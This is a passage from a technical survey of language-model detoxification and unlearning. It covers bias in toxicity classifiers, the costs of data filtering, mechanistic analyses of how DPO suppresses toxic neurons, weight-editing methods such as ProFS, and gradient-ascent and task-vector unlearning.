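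The error first affects the choice of training text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English (AAE), compared with 15.4% of tweets in what they call White Aligned English. The tweets may also have differed in content, so some of this gap may not be error. But a filter at that cut-off would discard AAE at almost twice the rate of White Aligned English, and AAE already made up only 0.07% of the documents in their training corpus.

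During generation, the error makes the model less likely to use harmless words. Suppose GeDi's small comment model gives "gay" a probability of 0.001 after the non-toxic marker and 0.004 after the toxic one, because the word was more common in its toxic examples. GeDi then estimates a 0.2 probability that the text is non-toxic. With $\omega=2$, it multiplies the word's probability by $0.2^2 = 0.04$, even if the sentence is friendly.

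Toxicity grading penalizes a model for writing a harmless sentence about gay men, so a model that avoids the subject scores better.

Toxicity scores also miss some abusive text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective often misses hate speech that uses no offensive words, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Such text can stay in the training data after filtering, and a language model that writes something similar will not get a worse toxicity score for it.

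### Lower scores and more false alarms

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on a large web corpus and compared three ways of making them less toxic. A training filter removed documents that the Perspective classifier scored above a toxicity cut-off. An output filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a second classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method, PPLM, changed the model's representations during generation.

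They used a separate classifier for the output filter so that Perspective would not both filter and grade. For the training filter they chose Perspective because it matched the evaluation most closely. These are the toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter, cut-off 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter, cut-off 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
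| Training filter, cut-off 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Output filter and training filter at 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Human raters then judged 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. Their average toxicity ratings fell roughly as the automatic scores did, so the methods did reduce toxicity. The raters disagreed with Perspective mainly about texts with high scores. After strong detoxification, they judged most texts scored above 0.75 to be harmless, including a description of a Belgian-style beer that scored 0.90.

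As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 400 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones, so 19% of the flagged texts are harmless. If detoxification leaves only 50 toxic texts, it flags 40 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so 71% of the flagged texts are harmless. Lowering the toxicity score further would then mostly mean removing harmless text.

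The false alarms were also more common for some subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's texts and in 4.1% of those with a toxicity score above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

Automatic toxicity scores and human ratings also differed on dialect. When the prompts were tweets, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability was 0.72 for African American English and 0.59 for White Aligned English, and the strictest filter lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after. But they rated only 100 texts per group, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

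### What the training filter cost

The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Welbl and colleagues measured the models' average next-word loss and their accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage:

| Cut-off | Documents kept | Loss on least toxic documents | Loss on most toxic documents | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
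| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

Filtering made toxic documents much harder for the model to predict, as intended. But at the strictest setting, it also made the model worse at predicting harmless text, and the model's overall performance was about as poor as that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Some of that damage may come from training on less varied text. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would help separate this effect from the effect of removing toxic text.

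Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among sentences about ethnic groups, loss rose most on those about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White Aligned English, although the former had already been harder to predict.

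Loss can hide such damage too. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it cannot raise the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by more than

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

A filter that rejected all but one in 100 million texts about female actors would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.18 per token, about as much as the strictest training filter added on harmless documents. Yet users would almost never see a text about female actors. A large increase in loss for one group is therefore evidence of harm, but a small increase is only weak evidence that the group is unaffected.

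### Harmless tweets that became as improbable as toxic ones

Xu and colleagues applied further training, PPLM and GeDi to a medium-sized GPT-2, using comments from Jigsaw's dataset. They then measured perplexity on tweets, including pairs with the same content in AAE and in White Aligned English, and 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perspective had rated all of the tweets with identity words non-toxic. Xu and colleagues report the following perplexities, shown here with the increase over ordinary GPT-2 in brackets:

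| Tweets | GPT-2 | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White Aligned English | 70 | 222 (3.2×) | 160 (2.3×) | 202 (2.9×) |
| Non-toxic, White Aligned English | 62 | 156 (2.5×) | 133 (2.1×) | 95 (1.5×) |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 (2.8×) | 425 (2.2×) | 328 (1.7×) |
| Non-toxic, minority identity | 129 | 425 (3.3×) | 555 (4.3×) | 384 (3.0×) |

All three methods raised perplexity by at least as large a factor on harmless tweets about minorities as on toxic tweets, and PPLM raised it by almost twice as much on the harmless ones. This strongly suggests that the methods were steering away from identity words as well as from abuse.

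The evidence on dialect is weaker at these settings. Perplexity rose by only slightly larger factors on AAE than on White Aligned English, and factors are the fairer comparison because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Xu and colleagues call the increase for AAE disproportionate, which is true in absolute terms. The gap becomes serious with stronger detoxification. Perplexity on AAE was about 3 times that on White Aligned English without GeDi, and about 385 times at the strongest setting they plotted.

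Some of the increase in every row probably comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. Further training hardly raised perplexity in Gehman and colleagues' experiment, which used web pages for both training and testing.

Crowd workers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They rated all the methods less toxic than GPT-2, but rated the quality of the text consistently lower for AAE prompts. They judged GeDi better than GPT-2 at staying on topic half as often with AAE prompts as with the others. If these workers were as unfamiliar with AAE as the people who label comments, their judgments of its fluency and style may be unreliable too.

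### Two failures in one model

Detoxification can fail by leaving toxic material in the model where the toxicity score does not measure it, or by destroying material that should have stayed. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GeDi failed in both ways. It left GPT-2's knowledge of toxic language in place and made the model three times worse, by perplexity, at predicting harmless tweets about minorities. Switching GeDi off would at least undo that damage.

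Changing the training data makes the damage permanent. In Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model, LAMBADA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while a linear classifier trained on the model's representations still detected toxic comments with an F-score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. A model can therefore lose a good deal of general ability and still represent the difference between toxic and harmless text almost as well as an unfiltered one, even though it never saw the discarded documents and so cannot be remembering them. Unlearning can fail in the same two ways, by leaving facts recoverable and by damaging knowledge it was supposed to keep.

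### Milder settings and better classifiers

Much of this damage was avoidable. Welbl and colleagues' mildest training filter reduced toxicity on toxic prompts about half as much as their strictest one, but lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.6 points instead of 15.2. Their output filter reduced toxicity even more, without changing the model's weights. Raters found the text from all of their methods about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

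Another option is to correct the classifier. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to make a hate speech classifier rely less on signs of AAE. They report substantially fewer false alarms on AAE and almost no loss in detecting hate speech. Elazar and Goldberg had shown that such training does not fully hide an attribute, but that matters less here because the aim is to reduce false alarms, which researchers can count directly.

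Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognize both toxicity and mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation, so that it could better tell the two apart. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding text that the classifier found non-toxic and penalizing departures from the original model. The toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.04. The perplexity of the generated text fell from 83 to 78 for prompts about African Americans and from 81 to 74 for prompts about Latino Americans, but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion.

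These results are promising, but the toxicity scores again came from Perspective. The perplexities were measured on text the model generated, so they do not show how well it handles text by or about these groups. Faal and colleagues also found that when they trained GPT-2 on the classifier's reward alone, without the penalty for departing from the original model, it produced strings of repeated fragments that were nontoxic but useless.

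### Scores that nobody will be able to repeat

Perspective's scores also changed over time as Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving its versions fixed labels. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that testing the same models at different times led to different conclusions. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version changed about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark.

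This retraining may explain a discrepancy between two studies. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, while Faal and colleagues reported 0.23 for the same model. The later study generated 20 continuations per prompt instead of 25, but if all prompts were equally risky, that would lower the figure only to about 0.41. It also used a smaller sample of prompts, so retraining is a plausible cause but not the only possible one. Reductions within one study are still meaningful if the researchers scored all their models at about the same time, but comparing a score from 2020 with one from 2022 is much riskier.

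Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested several scoring tools on African American English (AAE), including Perspective and the open-source Detoxify, and still found bias in most of them. Switching from Perspective to Detoxify would keep Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, because Detoxify's developers trained it on Jigsaw's datasets.

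Jigsaw plans to close Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare new classifiers with the old one. But the archive cannot score new text, so after the closure nobody will be able to test a new detoxification method on the scale that most earlier results use.

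## Where toxicity remains inside a detoxified model

Detoxification might erase the weights that produce insults or leave them in place but unused, and a toxicity score cannot distinguish the two. To tell which happened, researchers have to identify those weights in the original model and examine them again after detoxification. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

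### From a toxic direction to toxic vectors

The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position in the text, and every layer adds to these numbers. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and its list has 1,024 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time.

A value vector is a fixed list of weights that the feed-forward part can add to the residual stream. Each value vector $v_i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how much of it to add to the stream $x$:

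$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most of the negative ones close to zero. A key vector and its value vector make up a neuron, and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 98,304 in all.

A word's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with that word's stored vector, so adding a value vector that has a large dot product with the stored vector for "idiot" makes "idiot" more likely. Lee and colleagues used these dot products to list the words that a value vector promotes, following earlier work by Geva and colleagues.

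Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to choose which value vectors to examine, using 561,808 comments from Jigsaw's dataset, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe took the last layer's residual stream, averaged over the comment, as input and classified 94% of new comments correctly. Its weights form a toxic direction, and they selected the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. The examples they give promote profanity, sexual terms or insults such as "idiots" and "hypocritical".

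They also intervened on the stream to check that the model uses this direction. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that provoke extremely toxic text, and scored the continuations with Perspective. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's stream lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single value vector instead lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24 in both cases.

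These results confirm that the direction affects the output, but they are weaker evidence about how the model normally produces toxic text. Subtracting a fixed vector so close to the output changes each word's logit by roughly the same amount in every context, much as vocabulary shifting does. That would make profanity less likely no matter which part of the model produced it.

### What preference training changed

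Lee and colleagues then detoxified the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred to the other. They prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and used its normal continuations as the non-toxic text. For the toxic text, they used PPLM with their probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxicity. They generated 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after training on about 6,000.

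For a prompt $x$ with a non-toxic continuation $y^+$ and a toxic one $y^-$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability, $p$ is that of the model in training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the function that skip-gram training uses to turn a dot product into a probability. The loss falls when the non-toxic continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one. Unlike further training on harmless text, DPO thus acts directly on toxic text. But the loss depends only on the probabilities of the continuations, so it cannot distinguish a model that has lost the toxic value vectors from one that has stopped activating them.

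DPO lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 and raised perplexity to 23.3, but it hardly changed the weights. Every part of the model, including the toxic key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic value vectors therefore still promoted almost the same words, but their activations had dropped on the prompts that previously produced toxic text.

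Lee and colleagues explain this drop as a bypass. Suppose a toxic neuron's key vector has a dot product of 3 with the residual stream, so the layer adds about three times the neuron's value vector. If 3,000 neurons in earlier layers each change just enough to lower this dot product by 0.001, it falls to zero and the layer no longer adds that vector, even though the toxic neuron itself has not changed.

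The measurements fit this account. The residual stream shifted in a consistent direction after DPO, but surprisingly, most value vectors in the layers just before the toxic ones had moved in the opposite direction. These changes still produce the observed shift because most of GPT-2's activations are slightly negative. If a value vector changes by $-d$ and its activation is −0.1, the layer adds $0.1d$ to the stream.

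Lee and colleagues also showed that the toxic behavior could be restored, so DPO had suppressed it rather than removed it. The restoration is stronger evidence of this than the cosines, because small changes to many weights had halved the toxicity score and could in principle also have damaged the toxic vectors' function. They suspect that the changes stayed small because DPO discourages large departures from the original model.

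### A change spread over many neurons

The bypass explanation implies that toxicity fell mainly because the toxic neurons became less active. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, using the same training pairs and the same 1,199 prompts. They scored the output with Detoxify.

Their method was activation patching. They took the original model, set the activations of chosen neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell. If the toxic neurons were responsible for most of the effect, patching them alone should reproduce most of it. Yang and colleagues patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the toxic direction. In a separate test, they patched every neuron that contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO than before:

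| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All neurons with a lower toxic contribution patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Part of the difference could come from model size, because 256 neurons are 0.26% of GPT-2's total but 0.06% of Llama's. But size cannot explain all of it, because Mistral has as many neurons as Llama.

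After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancel, and the fall in toxicity is their net effect. The patch copies only the helpful changes, which explains how toxicity in the last column can be lower than with DPO itself in two of the models.

Yang and colleagues divide the neurons in the last column into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from the toxic direction and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. Any neuron with a nonzero activation and some overlap with the direction falls into one of these groups, so finding all four in every model is less informative than it sounds. They also report that neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active and those pointing away became more active. This follows from how they selected the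 neurons, given that the value vectors barely changed. Across all neurons, the change in activation was almost uncorrelated with how toxic the value vector was.

One of the four groups consists of neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations, the kind Lee and colleagues had studied. In GPT-2, patching this whole group, about 4,000 neurons, lowered toxicity to 0.407, achieving 41% of DPO's effect. Reduced activation of toxic neurons thus explains a substantial part of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but in the three newer models the same group accounted for only 2% to 7%. These shares are approximate, because patching holds each neuron at an average value regardless of the prompt.

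Lee and colleagues' claim that the toxic vectors survive DPO is well supported, since Yang and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.99 between value vectors before and after training in all four models. Lee and colleagues were also right that DPO makes small changes throughout the network, but wrong to assume that these changes work mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons. Many of the changes seem to lower the probability of toxic words directly, by adding slightly less of the toxic direction to the residual stream.

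Yang and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities in detoxified models are "merely thinly masked". Lee and colleagues restored the toxic behavior in GPT-2, which supports this. For the newer models, the evidence is that the changes were small, which suggests masking but doesn't test whether the toxic behavior can be recovered. DPO also harmed Llama's fluency, roughly doubling its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 7 to 15.

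Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of the original model's neurons by 1% each as it generated text, reducing the contribution of neurons that point towards toxicity and increasing the contribution of those that point away from it. Toxicity fell to DPO's level or below in all four models, but in a test of language quality the text overlapped somewhat less with the original Wikipedia continuations. The method left the original weights unchanged, as Wang and colleagues' adapters did.

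### Projection applied to a model's weights

If the toxic vectors survive training, one could edit them directly. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, did this with projection, and cited Bolukbasi and colleagues among their forerunners. Their method, ProFS, works on one layer at a time:

1. Run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtract the representation of each non-toxic sentence from that of its toxic partner.
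2. Delete from these differences the component along the average non-toxic representation, which mostly reflects common words such as "the" and "and".
3. Find the few directions that account for most of what remains. These directions, $u_1$ to $u_k$, span the toxic subspace.
4. Delete the toxic subspace from every value vector in the layer:

$$v'=v-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_j\cdot v)\,u_j$$

With $k=1$, this is the subtraction that Schmidt applied to word vectors in 2015. Uppaal and colleagues used two directions for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models, and edited only layers from about the middle upwards. In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to profanity, and the third and fourth to topics such as politics.

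The second step was essential for keeping the model fluent. With it, editing GPT-2 lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. Without it, toxicity fell further, to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

ProFS needs little data. With 50 pairs, it lowered toxicity to 30.6%, whereas DPO had almost no effect. It also tolerates wrong labels. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of 500 pairs, ProFS still lowered toxicity to 28.2%, but DPO made the model more toxic than the original. Swapping a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, which stays along the same line. Likewise, in the word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, "she" minus "he" and "he" minus "she" give the same gender direction.

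ProFS compares less favorably with DPO when DPO has enough data. Uppaal and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DPO on at most 2,000 pairs, and its toxicity fell from 48.0% to about 36%. Yang and colleagues used the full set of pairs and the same classifier, and DPO reduced the same model's toxicity from 54.5% to 21%. Their starting score was higher, so the difference in training data probably matters more than any difference in scoring.

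Projection also does less in a transformer than in a table of word vectors, because the edited value vectors are only one of several sources for the residual stream. Let $x$ be the stream that enters a layer, $a$ what the attention part adds, and $P$ the projection onto the toxic subspace. Leaving aside constant terms, the stream $x'$ after an edited layer satisfies

$$Px'=P(x+a)$$

because the feed-forward part can no longer add anything within the subspace. But whatever toxic component was already in the stream stays there, and attention can still add to it. The model therefore keeps a toxic direction in its representations even if the edit works perfectly.

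ProFS is also less selective than the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which exempted words such as "queen". It changes every value vector in the chosen layers, including any that the model needs for discussing toxic language. But the change is more permanent than steering, because someone who receives only the edited weights has no setting to switch off and cannot compute the deleted components from what remains in those vectors alone. Correlated information may still remain, as with Gonen and Goldberg's word vectors.

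Uppaal and colleagues found direct signs that knowledge of toxicity survives detoxification. They edited Mistral-7B using pairs that reflect a broad range of human preferences. The edited model recognized the intent of malicious requests that contained no toxic words and tended to refuse them. It could also still follow harmless instructions that contained toxic vocabulary. These results are desirable for a chatbot, but they mean that the edit changed how the model used its knowledge of toxic concepts without deleting it.

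### Searching for toxic layers

The methods described so far rely on a toxic direction. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, instead looked for whole layers that respond differently to toxic text. They tested five models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-2 and TinyLlama-1.1B.

Their first method, Meow2X, runs toxic and neutral prompts through a model, adds up the differences in average activation for each layer, and weakens the output of the highest-scoring layers during generation. The second, TRNE, uses gradients to select layers and then edits their weights. For an input $h$ to one of the edited weight matrices, the edit subtracts

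$$\alpha\,\frac{\mu\cdot h}{\|\mu\|^2}\,\delta$$

from the output, where $\mu$ is the average input for toxic text, $\delta$ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (Where the input and output differ in size, the method first converts $\delta$ to the output's size.)

Beniwal and Singh say that neutral text passes through unchanged because its inputs are at right angles to $\mu$. This seems unlikely, because Uppaal and colleagues found that the average representations of toxic and non-toxic sentences in GPT-2 point in almost the same direction. If that also holds for these models, the edit subtracts nearly as much from neutral text as from toxic text.

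The search found no common location across the models. It selected layers among the first seven in TinyLlama, but layers 19 to 23, near the output, in Llama. In Qwen, the largest differences were in early feed-forward layers, while in Gemma's later layers they were mainly in attention. These results support Beniwal and Singh's more cautious statement that the location of toxicity varies between models, rather than the claim in their abstract that it lies disproportionately in early feed-forward layers.

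They scored the output with two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard. These are selected results for TRNE applied to feed-forward layers, where the percentages are the share of outputs each classifier judged unsafe:

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | LlamaGuard | PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 2 | 0.4% to 0.0% | 28.2% to 24.8% | 29.9 to 30.7 |
| Llama | 5 | 5 | 2.2% to 1.0% | 37.8% to 32.2% | 22.2 to 24.8 |
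| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 4.4% to 3.0% | 44.6% to 29.8% | 17.6 to 19.5 |
| Qwen | 10 | 5 | 2.6% to 2.6% | 44.8% to 38.2% | 18.2 to 35.8 |
| Llama | 10 | 20 | 2.2% to 0.0% | 39.8% to 0.0% | 22.2 to 9,297 |

Both classifiers give the last row a perfect safety score because the model no longer writes coherent text. The milder edits raised perplexity only slightly, but most of the output that PolyGuard classified as unsafe remained.

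Meow2X also had mixed side effects. On one of the two datasets, strongly weakening Llama's feed-forward layers raised perplexity from 13.0 to 135.4. Beniwal and Singh write that a version that adapts the strength to each layer reliably avoids this, but in their table that version raised it from 13.6 to 139.3. Smaller changes in the table are hard to interpret because Gemma's perplexity on the same dataset ranged from 7.7 to 32.5 before any intervention.

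The two classifiers sometimes gave opposite results for the same edit. After edits to attention layers in TinyLlama and Llama, the share of output that PolyGuard classified as unsafe rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, while LlamaGuard's results improved. Beniwal and Singh suggest that PolyGuard also penalizes refusals.

### Small models and a narrow idea of toxicity

The largest model in these four studies has 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed account comes from GPT-2 Medium. Toxic neurons explained a much smaller share of DPO's effect in Llama than in GPT-2, so we have little basis for predicting what happens in models many times larger. Developers also train commercial models on many kinds of preference at once, but the DPO experiments on toxicity used a single set of artificial pairs. Uppaal and colleagues noticed that some of the "toxic" texts in those pairs were not toxic.

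This work also relies on a narrow definition of toxicity. Lee and colleagues used one probe both to find the toxic vectors and to generate the toxic half of the training pairs, so training on those pairs would be expected to affect those vectors. They trained the probe on Jigsaw's comments, and Perspective and Detoxify use much the same definition of toxicity as Jigsaw. The vectors found this way correspond largely to profanity. If a model stores polite contempt for a minority elsewhere, neither the probe nor the toxicity score is likely to reveal it.

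A single direction may not be enough to capture even the toxicity that these classifiers recognize. Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, corresponding to strong profanity, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of the three and away from it along another. Whether a neuron counts as toxic can therefore depend on the direction used, so the division into four groups no longer makes sense.

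Toxic vectors found after detoxification are also not enough to show that a model retains content from toxic documents, since even Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model could still represent toxicity. Filtered text still contains quotations, novels and dictionaries, so a model trained on it might also form some value vectors that promote insults. None of the four studies searched such a model for toxic vectors, so it is unclear how many of the vectors they found would have formed anyway. The same question arises when researchers look inside a model for traces of facts it has supposedly unlearned.

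## How debiasing and detoxification methods were reused for unlearning

By 2022, researchers were using the word "unlearning" both for making a model less toxic and for making it forget particular texts. Both kinds of work used the same four techniques: training a model to make unwanted text less likely, subtracting a change in its weights, subtracting logits, and removing a direction from its representations.

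### Training away from unwanted text

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, treated toxicity as something GPT-2 should unlearn. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and Perspective scores the continuations.
2. A program sorts all continuations so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own marker.
3. The model trains on all five groups, with the group's marker in front of each prompt.

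For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ from group $k$, with marker $r_k$, the training maximizes the average of

$$\log p(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-word training loss. KL measures how far the model's next-word probabilities $p$ differ from the original model's $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this difference. After training, the program always uses the marker of the least toxic group.

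Quark reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.035 on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts, compared with 0.128 for DExperts. Perspective provided both the training reward and the toxicity scores used in evaluation. Human raters also found that Quark reduced toxicity, judging its text less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%.

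The model still learns from its most toxic continuations, and it still produces more toxic text when given the markers for the worse groups. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing those markers before public release, but acknowledge that this would not fully prevent the behavior. Training on the least toxic group alone lowered toxicity further, but made the text much more repetitive.

Gradient ascent instead trains a model directly to make the unwanted text less likely. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-Neo models to maximize the next-word loss on passages the models had memorized, whereas ordinary training minimizes this loss.

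In the earlier example, the next word was "fool" with probability 0.67, "teacher" with 0.24 or "nurse" with 0.09. One step of gradient ascent against "fool", applied directly to the logits with a step size of 1, changes these probabilities to 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11. Each step lowers the logit of "fool" by one minus the word's probability, so the steps grow as the word becomes less likely. Unlike ordinary training, gradient ascent does not slow down as it succeeds, so it needs a stopping rule.

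Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten when two measures were both below their averages for text the model had never seen. The first, extraction likelihood, is calculated by having the model continue openings of different lengths from the passage and counting how many ten-token sequences in its output also occur in the rest of the passage. The second is how often the model's most likely next token matches the actual next token in the passage.

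Using gradient ascent to unlearn 32 passages at a time lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's extraction likelihood from 70.4% to 1.6%. Its average accuracy on nine language tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. Unlearning 128 passages at once lowered accuracy to between 34.8% and 50.2% in five runs, but unlearning them in four successive groups did almost no harm.

Targeting specific passages instead of toxicity made a better baseline possible, because a model's score on unseen text can approximate its score on a passage it never trained on. But the test checks for exact wording, so a model could pass it and still state the same fact in other words. The score of 1.6% is also well below the 5.5% for unseen text, which may mean that the model is avoiding the passages and so still retains some trace of them.

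Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent on both harmful answers and copyrighted text. Each step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{fgt}}-\epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{rdn}}-\epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

$L_{\text{fgt}}$ is the usual loss on the unwanted answers with its sign reversed. $L_{\text{rdn}}$ trains the model to answer the same prompts with unrelated text. $L_{\text{nor}}$ keeps the model's predictions on normal prompts close to the original model's, and the $\epsilon$ values are weights.

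The loss was a poor guide to forgetting. In a trial of gradient ascent on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the loss on harmful answers rose to about 60 after 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it was also answering normal questions with nonsense.

With the term for normal prompts included, gradient ascent reduced Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 54% to 2%. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned this model on a Harry Potter novel, then tried to make it forget the text. The share of prompts that produced text close to the original fell from 81% to zero, but most completions were a single character repeated.

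The researchers consider nonsense acceptable because their method has no examples of good answers to learn from. Nonsense may be good enough as a response to a harmful question. But a model that had never been trained on the Harry Potter novel would continue its sentences with ordinary prose, so retraining would not produce the unlearned model's repeated characters. The unlearned model also responds differently to passages from other books, so it must still recognize Harry Potter text in some way.

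### Subtracting a change in the weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, first made GPT-2 Large more toxic by fine-tuning it on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta)$$

The difference in brackets is called a task vector. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, the new weight with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0.47. DExperts without its expert uses the same formula with logits in place of weights. The two methods would give the same output if logits changed in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true for small changes.

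| Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Further training on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Subtracting the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. Gradient ascent got the best possible toxicity score by destroying the model.

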